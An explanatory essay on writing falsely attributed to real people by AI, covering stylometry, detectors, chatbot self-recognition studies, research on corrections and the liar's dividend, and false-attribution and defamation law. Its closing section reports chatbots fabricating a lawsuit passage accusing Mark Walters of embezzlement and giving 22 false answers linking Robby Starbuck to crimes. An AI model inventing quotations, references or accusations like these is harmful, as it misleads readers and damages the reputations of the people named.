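A clear mismatch in style supports a denial if the disputed text is long enough and the comparison texts are of the same kind. A match is weak evidence against a denial if someone may have forged the text deliberately. Fine-tuning a model on an author's works and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81. Chatbots that invent references when answering ordinary questions are not fine-tuned this way, but they usually produce only a title or a sentence or two, which is too little for stylometry.

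### Recognising one's own writing

All of these experiments asked someone other than the writer to judge. No controlled experiment seems to have asked writers to tell their own passages from good imitations, so the evidence on whether they can do this consists of anecdotes and one related study.

The novelist V. V. Ganeshananthan told Lit Hub that a teacher had sent her some students' papers on her work, one of which quoted a sentence from her novel *Brotherless Night*. She thought, "That sounds like me", but did not remember writing it. She had to search a PDF of the book to find out that the sentence was not there. It is unclear whether a chatbot had made it up.

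Vauhini Vara, another novelist, persuaded Chakrabarty to fine-tune a model on her work. The model then imitated passages from a novel she had not yet published. Vara could not always find her own voice in the samples. Her friend Karan Mahajan, a novelist who has known her and her writing for decades, could not tell her passages from the model's. Vara had chosen some passages because she thought they might pass for AI, so the test was harder than recognising a typical page of her work.

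*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) describes a larger study in which people edited AI-written drafts to match their personal style. The researchers used style-measuring software to compare the edited drafts with text the participants had written unaided. The software's scores correlated only weakly with the participants' own ratings of how much a draft sounded like them. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026), which reanalysed the data, gives a correlation of 0.24. It also reports that participants rated their drafts as authentic even when the software still found traces of AI style.

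Unlike a named author faced with a forgery, these participants had just edited the text, so they had good reason to feel that it was theirs. Even so, "it sounds like me" appears to be a loose standard that a text can meet without closely matching the person's usual style. Someone with poor source memory for old work would be unwise to rely on it.

### What a detector can add

AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not whether a particular person did. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted imitations, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models and none of the human passages. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted imitations and none of those from fine-tuned models.

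A "human" verdict is thus about 33 times as likely for a human passage as for a prompted imitation, but only 1.03 times as likely as for a fine-tuned imitation. A named author seldom knows how a forger worked, so a "human" verdict should carry little weight against the author's denial. The results also depend on which model wrote the imitation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPTZero classed almost all of GPT-4o's imitations of news articles as AI, but about 54% of the emails by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as human.

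A detector's finding that a text is AI-written helps the named author refute it only if they would not have used AI themselves. Steven Rosenbaum used chatbots to write and edit his own book, so a detector that flagged a page of it would not show that he had no part in that page. In Caroline Williams's case, the detector's result helped explain how the impostor worked, but did not show that the impostor was someone other than Williams.

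Searching for distinctive phrases may be more useful. In July 2026, after readers alleged that a machine had written a prize-winning short story, Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* pointed out that a detector cannot show which of a text's expressions also appear in existing sources. Ai2, a research institute, has a search engine that counts how often a phrase occurs in very large collections of text. A named author could search their own work in a similar way to find copied sentences of the kind Gemini 3 Pro produced.

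### Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a text

People also paste a disputed text into a chatbot and ask whether the chatbot wrote it. A chatbot normally cannot look up what it has written for other users, so it has to judge from the text alone, and most models do this badly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on their own and each other's texts. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but most scored below that, and they did worse on longer texts. Most rarely answered "yes". When asked which of the ten had written a text, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

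Other studies have had better results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one that found that models had some ability to recognise their own text, and another that found clearly above-chance results for some models but not others. In a third, models chose the answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it. The result seems to depend on how researchers ask the question, and a member of the public will probably not ask it in the way that works best.

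A model's "yes" is not much more informative than its "no". *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that a small model from Meta answered "yes" for about 35% of the texts it had not written. Even if it had answered "yes" for every text it did write, a "yes" would have been less than three times as likely for its own text as for someone else's. The researchers raised this rate of false "yes" answers to about 80% by changing the model's internal activity.

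The models may have the relevant information despite their poor answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a model's internal activity differs clearly between its own news summaries and human ones, even when the summaries are very short. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predict the next word with more certainty after reading their own text than after reading another model's. But a chatbot user sees only the reply, which may not reflect these differences.

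Separate software does far better. Gupta and Ishihara trained simple classifiers to identify whether a review came from a person or from one of their six models, and the classifiers were right about 87% of the time. This method works when the analyst has samples from every candidate. It also can't show who requested the text, since the named author could have used the same chatbot as a forger.

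## Audience experiments on whether a denial repairs a reputation

Stylometry cannot show who wrote a two-line quotation, so the named author often has to ask readers to take a denial on trust. Some readers will not believe it. Those who do may still think worse of the author, because people often keep relying on information after accepting that it was false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

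### The warehouse fire

In the classic experiments, participants learn about a warehouse fire one short report at a time. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Displacing misinformation about events*, describe the version that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988. Participants were told that the warehouse contained badly stored flammable chemicals, and some were later told that it contained none. Those who received the correction could correctly answer that there were no chemicals in the warehouse and still blame the chemicals for the fire.

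The effect occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, so forgetting does not fully explain it. A more likely reason is that the correction removes the cause of the fire without replacing it, and people seem to prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct one with a gap. When Johnson and Seifert offered arson as another cause in 1994, it replaced the chemicals in people's explanations.

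Misinformation has, on average, a small influence on people after it has been corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The remaining influence was a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was only just statistically significant.

Researchers disagree about how much a correction achieves. Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies of false claims about science and found that corrections improved beliefs by 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. They concluded that such corrections fail on average. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes this, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) restate their finding in a reply. A claim about vaccines or the climate is also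 rather different from a claim about what one person said.

### Belief echoes

Emily Thorson, a political scientist, tested how people view someone after a false claim about that person has been corrected. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports three experiments on negative political claims, and *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes one of them. In that experiment, one group read a news article that contained a false claim about a candidate and then a correction. A second group read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither the claim nor the correction.

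The correction eliminated participants' belief in the claim, but people who had read the claim still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen it. Thorson calls this leftover effect on attitudes a belief echo. It appeared even when the correction came immediately, and almost no newspaper publishes corrections that quickly.

Thorson's earlier dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2014), distinguishes two ways an echo can arise. An affective echo is largely unconscious and arises when the bad news affects people's feelings about the candidate more strongly than the correction does. A cognitive echo involves deliberate reasoning. The reader accepts that the claim is false but decides that its existence makes other bad things about the candidate more likely to be true. The people who told Jemele Hill that a fake quotation sounded like something she would say reasoned in much the same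 way.

According to the dissertation, affective echoes occurred whichever party people supported, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the claim fitted their political views. Echoes may be less widespread than that. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Thorson's experiment on a candidate falsely accused of taking donations from a convicted felon, the echo appeared only among people who supported the other party. If that is typical, a false quotation will do most of its lasting damage among people who already disliked the person quoted.

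### Later tests with candidates and strangers

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found that false accusations still damaged impressions of candidates after being refuted. In two online experiments, Americans read mock social media posts about fictional candidates. The posts gave few clues to the candidates' parties, so the result did not rely on party loyalty. Some posts accused a candidate of misconduct, and a second post either refuted the accusation or said something unrelated. Other candidates faced no accusation.

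People rated candidates with refuted accusations lower than candidates whom nobody had accused. The standardised difference was 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. It fell to about 0.27 within half an hour and was still 0.27 after two days. Refutations nevertheless greatly reduced the damage. Ratings fell from people's first impressions by about 1.3 on the same kind of scale when an accusation went unrefuted, and by about 0.4 when a refutation followed. The difference between refuted and unaccused candidates persisted when the analysis included only candidates whose posts participants later recognised correctly, so participants had not simply forgotten the refutation.

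Mickelberg and colleagues found more encouraging results. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, most of them dull. One might say that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, and a later statement, marked as a retraction, said that he did not. Participants discounted the retracted claim entirely in two of the three experiments, but in the third it still lowered their opinion of John. Ecker and Rodricks had earlier found no lasting effect from a retracted claim that a student had slapped his girlfriend.

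Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a retracted claim may persist when it fits what people already believe about someone's group. Participants knew nothing about John, whereas many people expect politicians to misbehave. The format may also matter. Participants had little reason to doubt a statement marked as a retraction, but people can choose whether to believe a refutation posted on social media. On this evidence, a little-known chemist credited with an invented paper might fully regain their reputation once people accept the denial, but a columnist with many enemies probably would not.

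### What makes a correction work better

Nyhan and Reifler tested whether another explanation can restore a reputation, as the arson explanation displaced the one about chemicals. In October 2012 they showed 1,000 Americans a series of news items about a fictional Alaska state senator, Don Swensen, who had suddenly resigned. A control group read only about the resignation. The other three groups also read that he might have resigned because of a bribery investigation.

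One of these groups received no answer to the suggestion. Another read Swensen's denial and a letter from prosecutors confirming that he was not under investigation. The last group read both and also learned that he had actually resigned because a university had appointed him president, which he had to keep quiet until his predecessor stepped down.

| What people read after the resignation | Opinion of Swensen, compared with control (six-point scale) | Belief that he took bribes or broke the law, compared with control (five-point scale) |
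|---|---|---|
| The suggestion of bribery | −0.58 | +0.78 |
| The suggestion, his denial and the letter | −0.39 | +0.55 |
| All of these and the actual reason | About +0.08 | About +0.06 |

The denial and the letter repaired only about a third of the damage. When the actual reason for Swensen's resignation was added, the differences from the control group were too small to distinguish from chance. The prestige of his new job as a university president may explain some of the improvement in opinion, but it is no obvious reason to think him less likely to have taken bribes. The explanation's advantage over the denial was less clear when Nyhan and Reifler weighted the sample to match the population. On average, even people who had read the explanation thought it "somewhat likely" that Swensen had resigned because of a bribery investigation.

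In the experiment, the claim that Swensen had taken a bribe was innuendo, never stated as fact. Nyhan and Reifler cite 1981 work by Wegner and colleagues showing that such innuendo can be damaging, even when phrased as a question. This is a problem for anyone reporting on a disputed attribution, because a headline asking whether a professor really wrote a racist article associates the professor with racism for people who read no further, even if the story clears the professor.

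Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original falsehood, and worse when they are delayed. Ars Technica corrected its own story in an editor's note only two days after publication, which probably helped Scott Shambaugh more than his own blog post could have, but the false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre stood for more than two weeks. Thorson found echoes even after immediate corrections, so speed does not solve the problem entirely.

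In a separate report, Nyhan and Reifler list three common reasons why corrections fail: people don't trust the source, the correction doesn't replace the false explanation, or it focuses on denying the false claim instead of stating the true one. People falsely named as authors can easily avoid the third problem if they know what they did write. They could give readers something to remember by saying "My only article about the judge was a review of her memoir" instead of "I never called the judge corrupt", which mostly reminds readers of the accusation.

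### Experiments with AI-made fakes

Two teams published experiments in 2026 on whether people disregard AI-made video when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake (a realistic AI-made video) in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted to taking a bribe. Participants then rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes").

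In the first experiment, participants who had read a warning that the video was a deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 among those who watched a version with the incriminating words obscured. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the difference, because participants who said they thought the video was fake also averaged 0.87, and more than half of them cited its content as a reason to think Carter guilty. The warning still helped somewhat, since the average in the second experiment was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with one. A third experiment, with a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat, showed a similar pattern.

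These results may exaggerate the problem. Participants judged a fictional man by a video that was fake within the fiction, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested a case closer to fabricated attribution. In two experiments with 1,250 British participants each, a deepfake showed a woman on a podcast saying that she had seen a local politician flee a car crash. The woman corresponds to the named author, since the AI fabricated her statement, and the politician to the person the work is about. A warning made viewers less likely to believe the politician was guilty, but they still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who had not seen the video did.

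In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Combining a warning with the unflattering introduction reduced the video's effect by only about half, compared with introducing her as a respected doctor and giving no warning. Spearing and colleagues point out that discrediting the apparent speaker raises an ethical problem, because it can harm the reputation of someone who never said the words. They did not measure this harm, since their questions about guilt concerned only the politician.

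Another experiment tested how a misleading AI-written text influenced people's reasoning. A general warning that AI systems make mistakes had no effect alone, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the text's influence. This is some reason to mention AI when denying an invented quotation, although the experiment measured how people reasoned about the text's claims, not what they thought of a supposed author.

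These experiments measured opinions of politicians, strangers and people who appeared to confess in videos. None measured damage to a named author's reputation. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people a text that an AI invented and attributed to a real writer, then measured their opinion of that writer before and after a denial.

### How a named author's denial compares

Saying "an AI invented it" gives readers the explanation that a bare denial lacks. They want to know why an article exists, or seems to exist, under the name of someone who did not write it, and most will understand that a chatbot made it up. This explanation works best when only a title was invented and no text exists. If the text is on a newspaper's website, readers will also want to know how it got there, as they did in Caroline Williams's case.

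The explanation comes from the person who benefits from it, which weakens it. In Nyhan and Reifler's experiment, by contrast, the news reports stated Swensen's new job as fact, so participants had little reason to suspect him of making it up. His denial was backed by a letter from prosecutors but still repaired only a third of the damage. A named author who blames a chatbot without evidence is in a worse position than Swensen was with the letter.

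"I do not remember writing it" is weaker than any correction these studies tested. Participants were told that the claim was false, or at least given evidence against it, and some still used the claim. An author who does not remember has not said that the attribution is false, so a reader can believe the answer and still think that the author probably wrote the article. People also say they do not remember when they want to avoid admitting something, because that is hard to disprove. When the author is honestly unsure, it is better to say what they are checking and then report what they found.

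A denial helps the supposed author of a fabricated work more than it helps the person the work is about. If a chatbot invents an article in which a well-known economist accuses a banker of fraud, the economist can say, "I never wrote that." Readers then know that the economist did not make the accusation, but not whether the banker committed fraud. The banker needs a separate refutation, and some harm to the banker's reputation may remain even after that.

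### The liar's dividend

People who really said something damaging can also blame AI. Legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing statement. Some then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician, and others read none.

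In some of the responses, the politician falsely called the story fake, stressing in one version that nobody can tell what is true any more and blaming political opponents in another. When participants had read about the scandal in text, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.19 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.24 in a repeat. The second raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first of these experiments, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

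The same tactic mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video. The only clear gain was 0.14 standard deviations, in the repeat experiment, for politicians who blamed their opponents. People probably trust video more than text, though the wording of the denials may also have contributed. After a video, the politician claimed that someone had made a deepfake, a more specific accusation than saying that a written story is false.

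Calling a text story fake was also more effective than apologising or staying silent, and at least as effective as a simple denial. But it did not consistently make people disbelieve the story. Some participants may have supported the politician for fighting back, or because the response gave them an excuse to remain loyal. An academic or a novelist has no party supporters to rally, so they may benefit less.

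These results are bad news for honest people, because false claims of fakery work best against text, and invented articles and quotations are almost always text. Schiff and colleagues suggest that there may be no "truth-teller's dividend" for people who rebut real deepfakes, although they tested only false claims. Listeners have good reason to be sceptical of a denial, since it is evidence of innocence only to the extent that innocent people are more likely than guilty ones to make it.

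Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of people falsely credited with an offensive quotation deny it, and that 20% of people who really said such a thing also deny it. A denial is then 4.75 times as likely from an innocent person, and a listener who first thought the quotation equally likely to be real or fake should be about 83% confident that it is fake. If more guilty people deny their words by claiming that a chatbot invented them, so that 60% do, the ratio falls to about 1.6 and the listener's confidence to 61%, even though innocent people deny as often as before. To regain that confidence, an innocent person needs evidence that a guilty person would struggle to produce, such as a statement from the supposed publisher that it never ran the article.

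## Legal claims over words a person never wrote

A court can order a publisher to pay damages or remove a name from an article, even if readers don't believe the named author's denial. But the named author needs a legal claim that fits the case. The most familiar is defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation (libel, if they are in writing). The law also requires publication, which means only that the statement reached someone other than the person it is about. The false statement usually describes the claimant, but in a fabricated attribution it can be the byline itself.

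### When a false credit is libel

Florence Ben-Oliel earned her living by lecturing and writing about life in Palestine. On 15 April 1923, a New York newspaper ran an article under her name about how matchmakers in Palestine found brides for boys of thirteen or fourteen. Ben-Oliel said that she had not written it, that no such customs existed, and that anyone who knew the country would know this. The lower courts dismissed her case because they saw no libel in the article.

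Crane (1929), writing for New York's highest court in *Ben-Oliel v. Press Publishing Co*, disagreed. In Crane's view, a newspaper libels a doctor if it calls them an ignorant quack, and also if it prints a statement in their name that describes a bungled treatment, because the statement makes the doctor appear to expose their own ignorance. Since the article attacked Ben-Oliel in her profession, she did not have to prove that it had cost her any money.

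Most readers of the newspaper probably noticed nothing wrong. The harm came from errors that only people who knew the subject could see, much like the mistaken rule of libel law credited to Mark Sableman. Crane's reasoning fits language models fairly well because they often produce text that looks competent to everyone except specialists. But the court decided only that Ben-Oliel had a case if her allegations were true, which she still had to prove.

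The leading American case on false quotations is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had been projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until its board dismissed him. Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length for *The New Yorker*, and her article made him seem vain and reckless, largely through quotations attributed to him. Masson sued, saying that Malcolm had made some of them up.

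The Court described two ways a false quotation can injure someone. It can attribute an untrue fact to the speaker, as when an official appears to admit to a criminal conviction he never had. Or it can suggest that the speaker has a bad trait or an attitude they do not hold, whether or not the content is true. Malcolm had quoted Masson as predicting that other analysts would call him the greatest analyst who ever lived, after Freud. Such a boast could hurt him however good an analyst he was. The Court added that self-condemning words can be more damaging than another person's criticism, because people seldom say such things about themselves unless they are true.

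Masson argued that a writer who knowingly changes a quotation, beyond correcting the grammar, knowingly publishes a falsehood. The Court thought this too strict, because reporters often reconstruct speech from notes. It held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Justice White objected that under this rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much".

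The majority also rejected the lower court's much looser rule, which protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own, not the writer's interpretation. This weakens Peter Vandermeersch's defence about paraphrases. But Lee McIntyre, who accepted the ideas in the quotation falsely attributed to him, would probably have lost under *Masson*, because the invented words did not change his meaning much.

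The Court could apply this test because Masson had been recorded on more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm quoted him as saying that he was "like an intellectual gigolo" to two senior colleagues, but on the tape he said that they considered him too junior to be seen with. The Court thought that a jury could find this difference material, since a gigolo trades integrity for gain. Malcolm also quoted him as saying that he changed his middle name because "it sounded better", while on the tape he said he "just liked it", a difference the Court found immaterial. It held that five of the six disputed passages could go to a jury.

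The recordings also helped Malcolm by showing that Masson had said some of the things he originally complained about almost exactly as she printed them, and those passages dropped out of the case. For the remaining passages, Malcolm said that some conversations were not recorded and that she had typed up her notes and thrown away the originals. Masson swore he had not said the words. At that stage a court had to assume he was right except where the tapes contradicted him, so the typed notes could not settle the dispute without a trial.

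Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found that some of the quotations were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not been reckless. In 1995, after the verdict, Malcolm announced that she had found a missing notebook containing three of the disputed quotations. It had apparently been in her house all along, which meant the forty hours of tape were a less complete record than they had seemed.

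Recklessness mattered because Masson was a public figure. In the United States, public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Despite its name, actual malice has nothing to do with spite. It means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A reporter who copies an invented quotation from a chatbot and honestly believes it has probably been careless, and carelessness is not enough. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. (How these rules apply to the companies that make chatbots is a separate problem, which arose when Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck sued some of them.)

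### The British right against false attribution

In 1816 a London publisher, James Johnston, advertised poems by Lord Byron that Byron had not written. Byron had left England, so others gave evidence of circumstances that made his authorship very unlikely. Johnston would not swear that he believed the poems were Byron's, and the Lord Chancellor ordered him to stop selling them under Byron's name. The complaint in *Byron v. Johnston* concerned the false name, and nobody had to show that the poems made Byron look wicked or incompetent.

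Parliament later made this kind of protection a separate right. Open Rights Group's *Moral rights* traces it to the Copyright Act 1956, and it is now in section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. A person has the right not to have a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work falsely attributed to them as author. The attribution can be express or implied, and the section does not mention reputation.

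Anyone who issues copies of a work to the public with a false credit infringes the right, even if they had no reason to think the credit was false. Someone who performs the work, communicates it to the public, or sells copies as a business infringes only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the credit was false. A magazine that prints an impostor's article could therefore be liable at once, while a website that publishes the same article probably becomes liable only when it knows, or has reason to believe, that the byline is false.

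Alan Clark, a Conservative politician known for his published diaries, relied on section 84 in the 1990s against the Evening Standard, which was running a weekly column called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary" with his photograph. The introduction named the real writer, Peter Bradshaw, in capitals and explained that he was imagining what Clark might have written. *Law report* (O'Hanlon, 1998) describes how Mr Justice Lightman found that a substantial number of readers would still take Clark for the author. The Independent reported that the judge said it was no defence that more careful readers would not have been misled, and put the Evening Standard's legal bill at about £250,000.

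Clark also won under the older law of passing off, which protects the goodwill attached to a name. That claim requires proof that people were misled and that damage is likely. The case summary *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd* explains that for passing off it was enough if one reasonable reading of the column would mislead many people, whereas section 84 required the judge to settle on a single meaning. Lightman allowed the newspaper to continue the parody as long as it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough, and its editor promised a special edition headed "Not Alan Clark's Diary". By the same reasoning, a small notice that a page contains AI-generated material may not correct the impression given by a large byline.

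### Trademarks and publicity rights in the United States

American copyright law gives a comparable right only to visual artists. Writers have tried trademark law instead, because the federal Lanham Act forbids misleading buyers about who produced or approved a product. In 1992 Stephen King won a challenge under the act to the title credit "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man" on a film that had little in common with his short story.

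The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of claim in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), where a company had sold another company's television series as its own. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever made the physical product, not whoever created the content. A writer can still argue that a false byline implies their approval, but must then show that their name means something to buyers. Most academics would struggle to show this, though King could do so easily. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge Oetken dismissed the trademark claims of two voice actors who accused a company of selling AI copies of their voices, but allowed their claims under New York's civil rights law to continue.

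Those surviving claims included New York's version of the right of publicity, which many states recognise in some form. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) explains that copying a creative work infringes copyright, while publicity rights concern the commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or professional reputation. An invented book can trade on a writer's name without copying any of the writer's work.

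In August 2023, a reader alerted Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, to about half a dozen books on Amazon that carried her name but that she had not written. They were on her usual subject, how to write and sell books, and she thought AI had probably generated them. When she complained, Amazon asked for trademark registration numbers. She had not registered her name, so Amazon closed the case and left the books on sale. It removed them after she wrote about the dispute on her blog and social media.

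Amazon had some reason to want evidence, because several authors may share a name. But a registered trademark was the wrong thing to ask for, since most writers do not have one and neither a publicity claim nor a Lanham Act claim over false endorsement requires one. Friedman was certain that she had not written the books, but she did not take the dispute to court, so we know how Amazon's complaint form worked but not what a judge would have decided.

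Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, sued the writing assistant Grammarly over Expert Review, a tool it launched in August 2025. According to MediaPost's *Journalist Sues Grammarly For Misappropriating Her Identity*, the tool cost $12 a month and offered to critique a user's text by "applying ideas from" well-known authors. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* lists Stephen King and Steven Pinker among them, along with more obscure academics, none of whom appear to have given permission. Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that she was one of the "experts".

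Angwin's complaint, filed on 11 March 2026 in federal court in New York, is a proposed class action on behalf of hundreds of people. Top Class Actions (2026) quotes its allegation that Grammarly used the experts' published work "to craft writing advice that these experts did not give". She relies on New York and California publicity law and on unjust enrichment, a claim to recover money that someone has gained unfairly. Because she did not sue for defamation, she does not have to show that the advice was bad, although she says that some of it was.

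The wording "applying ideas from" could have weakened a claim of false authorship, because Grammarly might reply that it never said Angwin wrote the comments. It matters less to a publicity claim, which depends on whether the company used her name to sell subscriptions. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, has switched the tool off, and Claim Depot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists names without consent* reports that the company promised to redesign it and give experts more control. Withdrawing the tool does not end a claim over the months when it was on sale. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John Koeltl as the judge. No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

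### A harmless article under the wrong name

Suppose a British health website publishes an accurate, well-written article about sleep. A chatbot wrote it, but the byline names a real science journalist in London who had no part in it. This is roughly what happened to Caroline Williams, except that in her case a human impostor placed the article.

A defamation claim would probably fail. Ben-Oliel had a case because the article made her look ignorant, while this article makes the journalist look competent. English law also requires serious harm to reputation. In *George v Cannell and another*, which reached the UK Supreme Court, the trial judge found that a recruiter's former boss had falsely and maliciously accused her of breaking her contract, but her defamation claim still failed because the harm was not serious enough. She also sued for malicious falsehood, which does not require damage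 to reputation. But that claim requires malice, and a website that carelessly trusted a freelancer would not have acted maliciously.

Section 84 fits much better because the article carries a false byline. Because the article is online, the journalist should write to the website first. If the website keeps the byline after receiving good evidence against it, it can hardly say it had no reason to believe the byline was false. A successful claim would likely bring an order to remove the name and perhaps a small sum. When the singer Dorothy Squires sued the News of the World over an article written as if by her, a jury awarded £4,300 for libel and only £100 for false attribution.

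An invented title with no text is a harder case, because section 84 protects against the false attribution of a work, and here no work exists. The reporters whose names ChatGPT attached to nonexistent Guardian articles would therefore probably have no claim under it. A one-line quotation may also be too short to count as a literary work. (Data protection law, which covers inaccurate personal data of any length, may help where section 84 does not.)

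An American journalist would have fewer legal options. Publicity law might cover a book falsely sold under the journalist's name, as in Friedman's dispute, but courts generally exempt news and comment on matters of public interest. New York courts have sometimes refused that exemption to heavily fictionalised material, so a claim might still succeed.

### If the claimant is not sure

No reported case appears to address what happens when a named author testifies that they cannot remember whether they wrote something, but the rules on who has to prove what give a fair idea of the likely outcome.

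| Claim | Who must prove authorship or its absence | Likely effect of "I am not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| US defamation | The claimant must prove that the attribution is false | Serious, unless other evidence fills the gap |
| English defamation | The publisher must prove truth, after the claimant shows defamatory meaning and serious harm | Smaller, because the publisher still needs evidence |
| Section 84 and passing off | The claimant must prove that the attribution is false | Other evidence can be enough, as it was for Byron |
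| US publicity rights | The claimant must prove commercial use of their name without consent | Small, unless the seller says the work is genuine |
| US trademark law | The claimant must prove likely confusion about who produced or approved the work | Serious if the claimant may have written or approved it |

Masson's sworn denial best illustrates the first row. It contradicted Malcolm's account, so a jury had to decide between them. If he had sworn only that he did not remember saying the words, he would not have contradicted her, and her typed notes might have ended the case before trial unless he had other evidence, such as a complete set of tapes.

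Most civil claims need only be proved more likely than not. With the made-up probabilities in the earlier worked example, "I do not remember it" would be enough to win on authorship, but a judge may be reluctant to find for a claimant who will not say outright that they did not write the work. A search of a complete archive that failed to find the work would be far more persuasive, and an archivist could testify to it without relying on the claimant's memory.

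In England, a publisher that prints a racist remark under a professor's name has to prove that the professor wrote it or that what it implies about the professor is true. A vague answer from the professor in court may help the publisher, but the publisher still needs that proof. Publicity claims mostly don't depend on the claimant's memory, so Angwin does not need to remember every piece of advice she has given. Authorship could matter if a seller insists that a book is real, because New York lets sellers use an author's name on works the author has sold under that name. A claimant might also forget having agreed to the use, but New York requires written consent, so the company should be able to produce the document.

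A claimant who is unsure whether they wrote something takes a risk by sounding certain, because a court can reduce the damages of a claimant who lies. Craig Wright, who says he invented Bitcoin, sued the podcaster Peter McCormack for calling him a fraud. McCormack stopped trying to prove that Wright was a fraud because a trial would cost too much, and Wright would normally have received substantial damages. According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, he got £1 because he had put forward a deliberately false account of how his reputation had suffered. A claimant who denies on oath having written an old article may be honestly mistaken, but if the article turns up, they will have to persuade the judge of that.

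## Defamation suits against chatbot makers

Jeffrey Masson sued the writer and the magazine that had published words under his name. When a chatbot invents an article in answer to a private question, there is no writer or magazine to sue, so claimants have sued the companies that make the chatbots. So far, those suing for defamation have been people the false text described, and nobody seems to have sued as its supposed author.

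American states define defamation in slightly different ways. Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a claimant under Delaware law must prove that a defamatory statement referred to them, reached a third party who would understand its defamatory meaning, and caused injury. A public figure must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

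Section 230, a 1996 federal law, usually shields websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own system, and the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that Section 230 does not protect those answers. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss the Delaware case.

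### One invented lawsuit and 22 false answers

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) in a case filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint did not involve Walters. When Riehl asked for the passage about him, ChatGPT made one up. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces its opening, which describes Walters as the foundation's treasurer "since at least 2012" and accuses him of breaching his duties. The passage falsely accused Walters and also attributed to the foundation and its lawyers words they had never filed.

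Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 answers from its AI tools, dated between 14 August and 17 October of that year. The answers falsely linked him to sexual assaults, criminal convictions, a shooting and the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, among other things. Google does not argue that any of the answers is true. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case.

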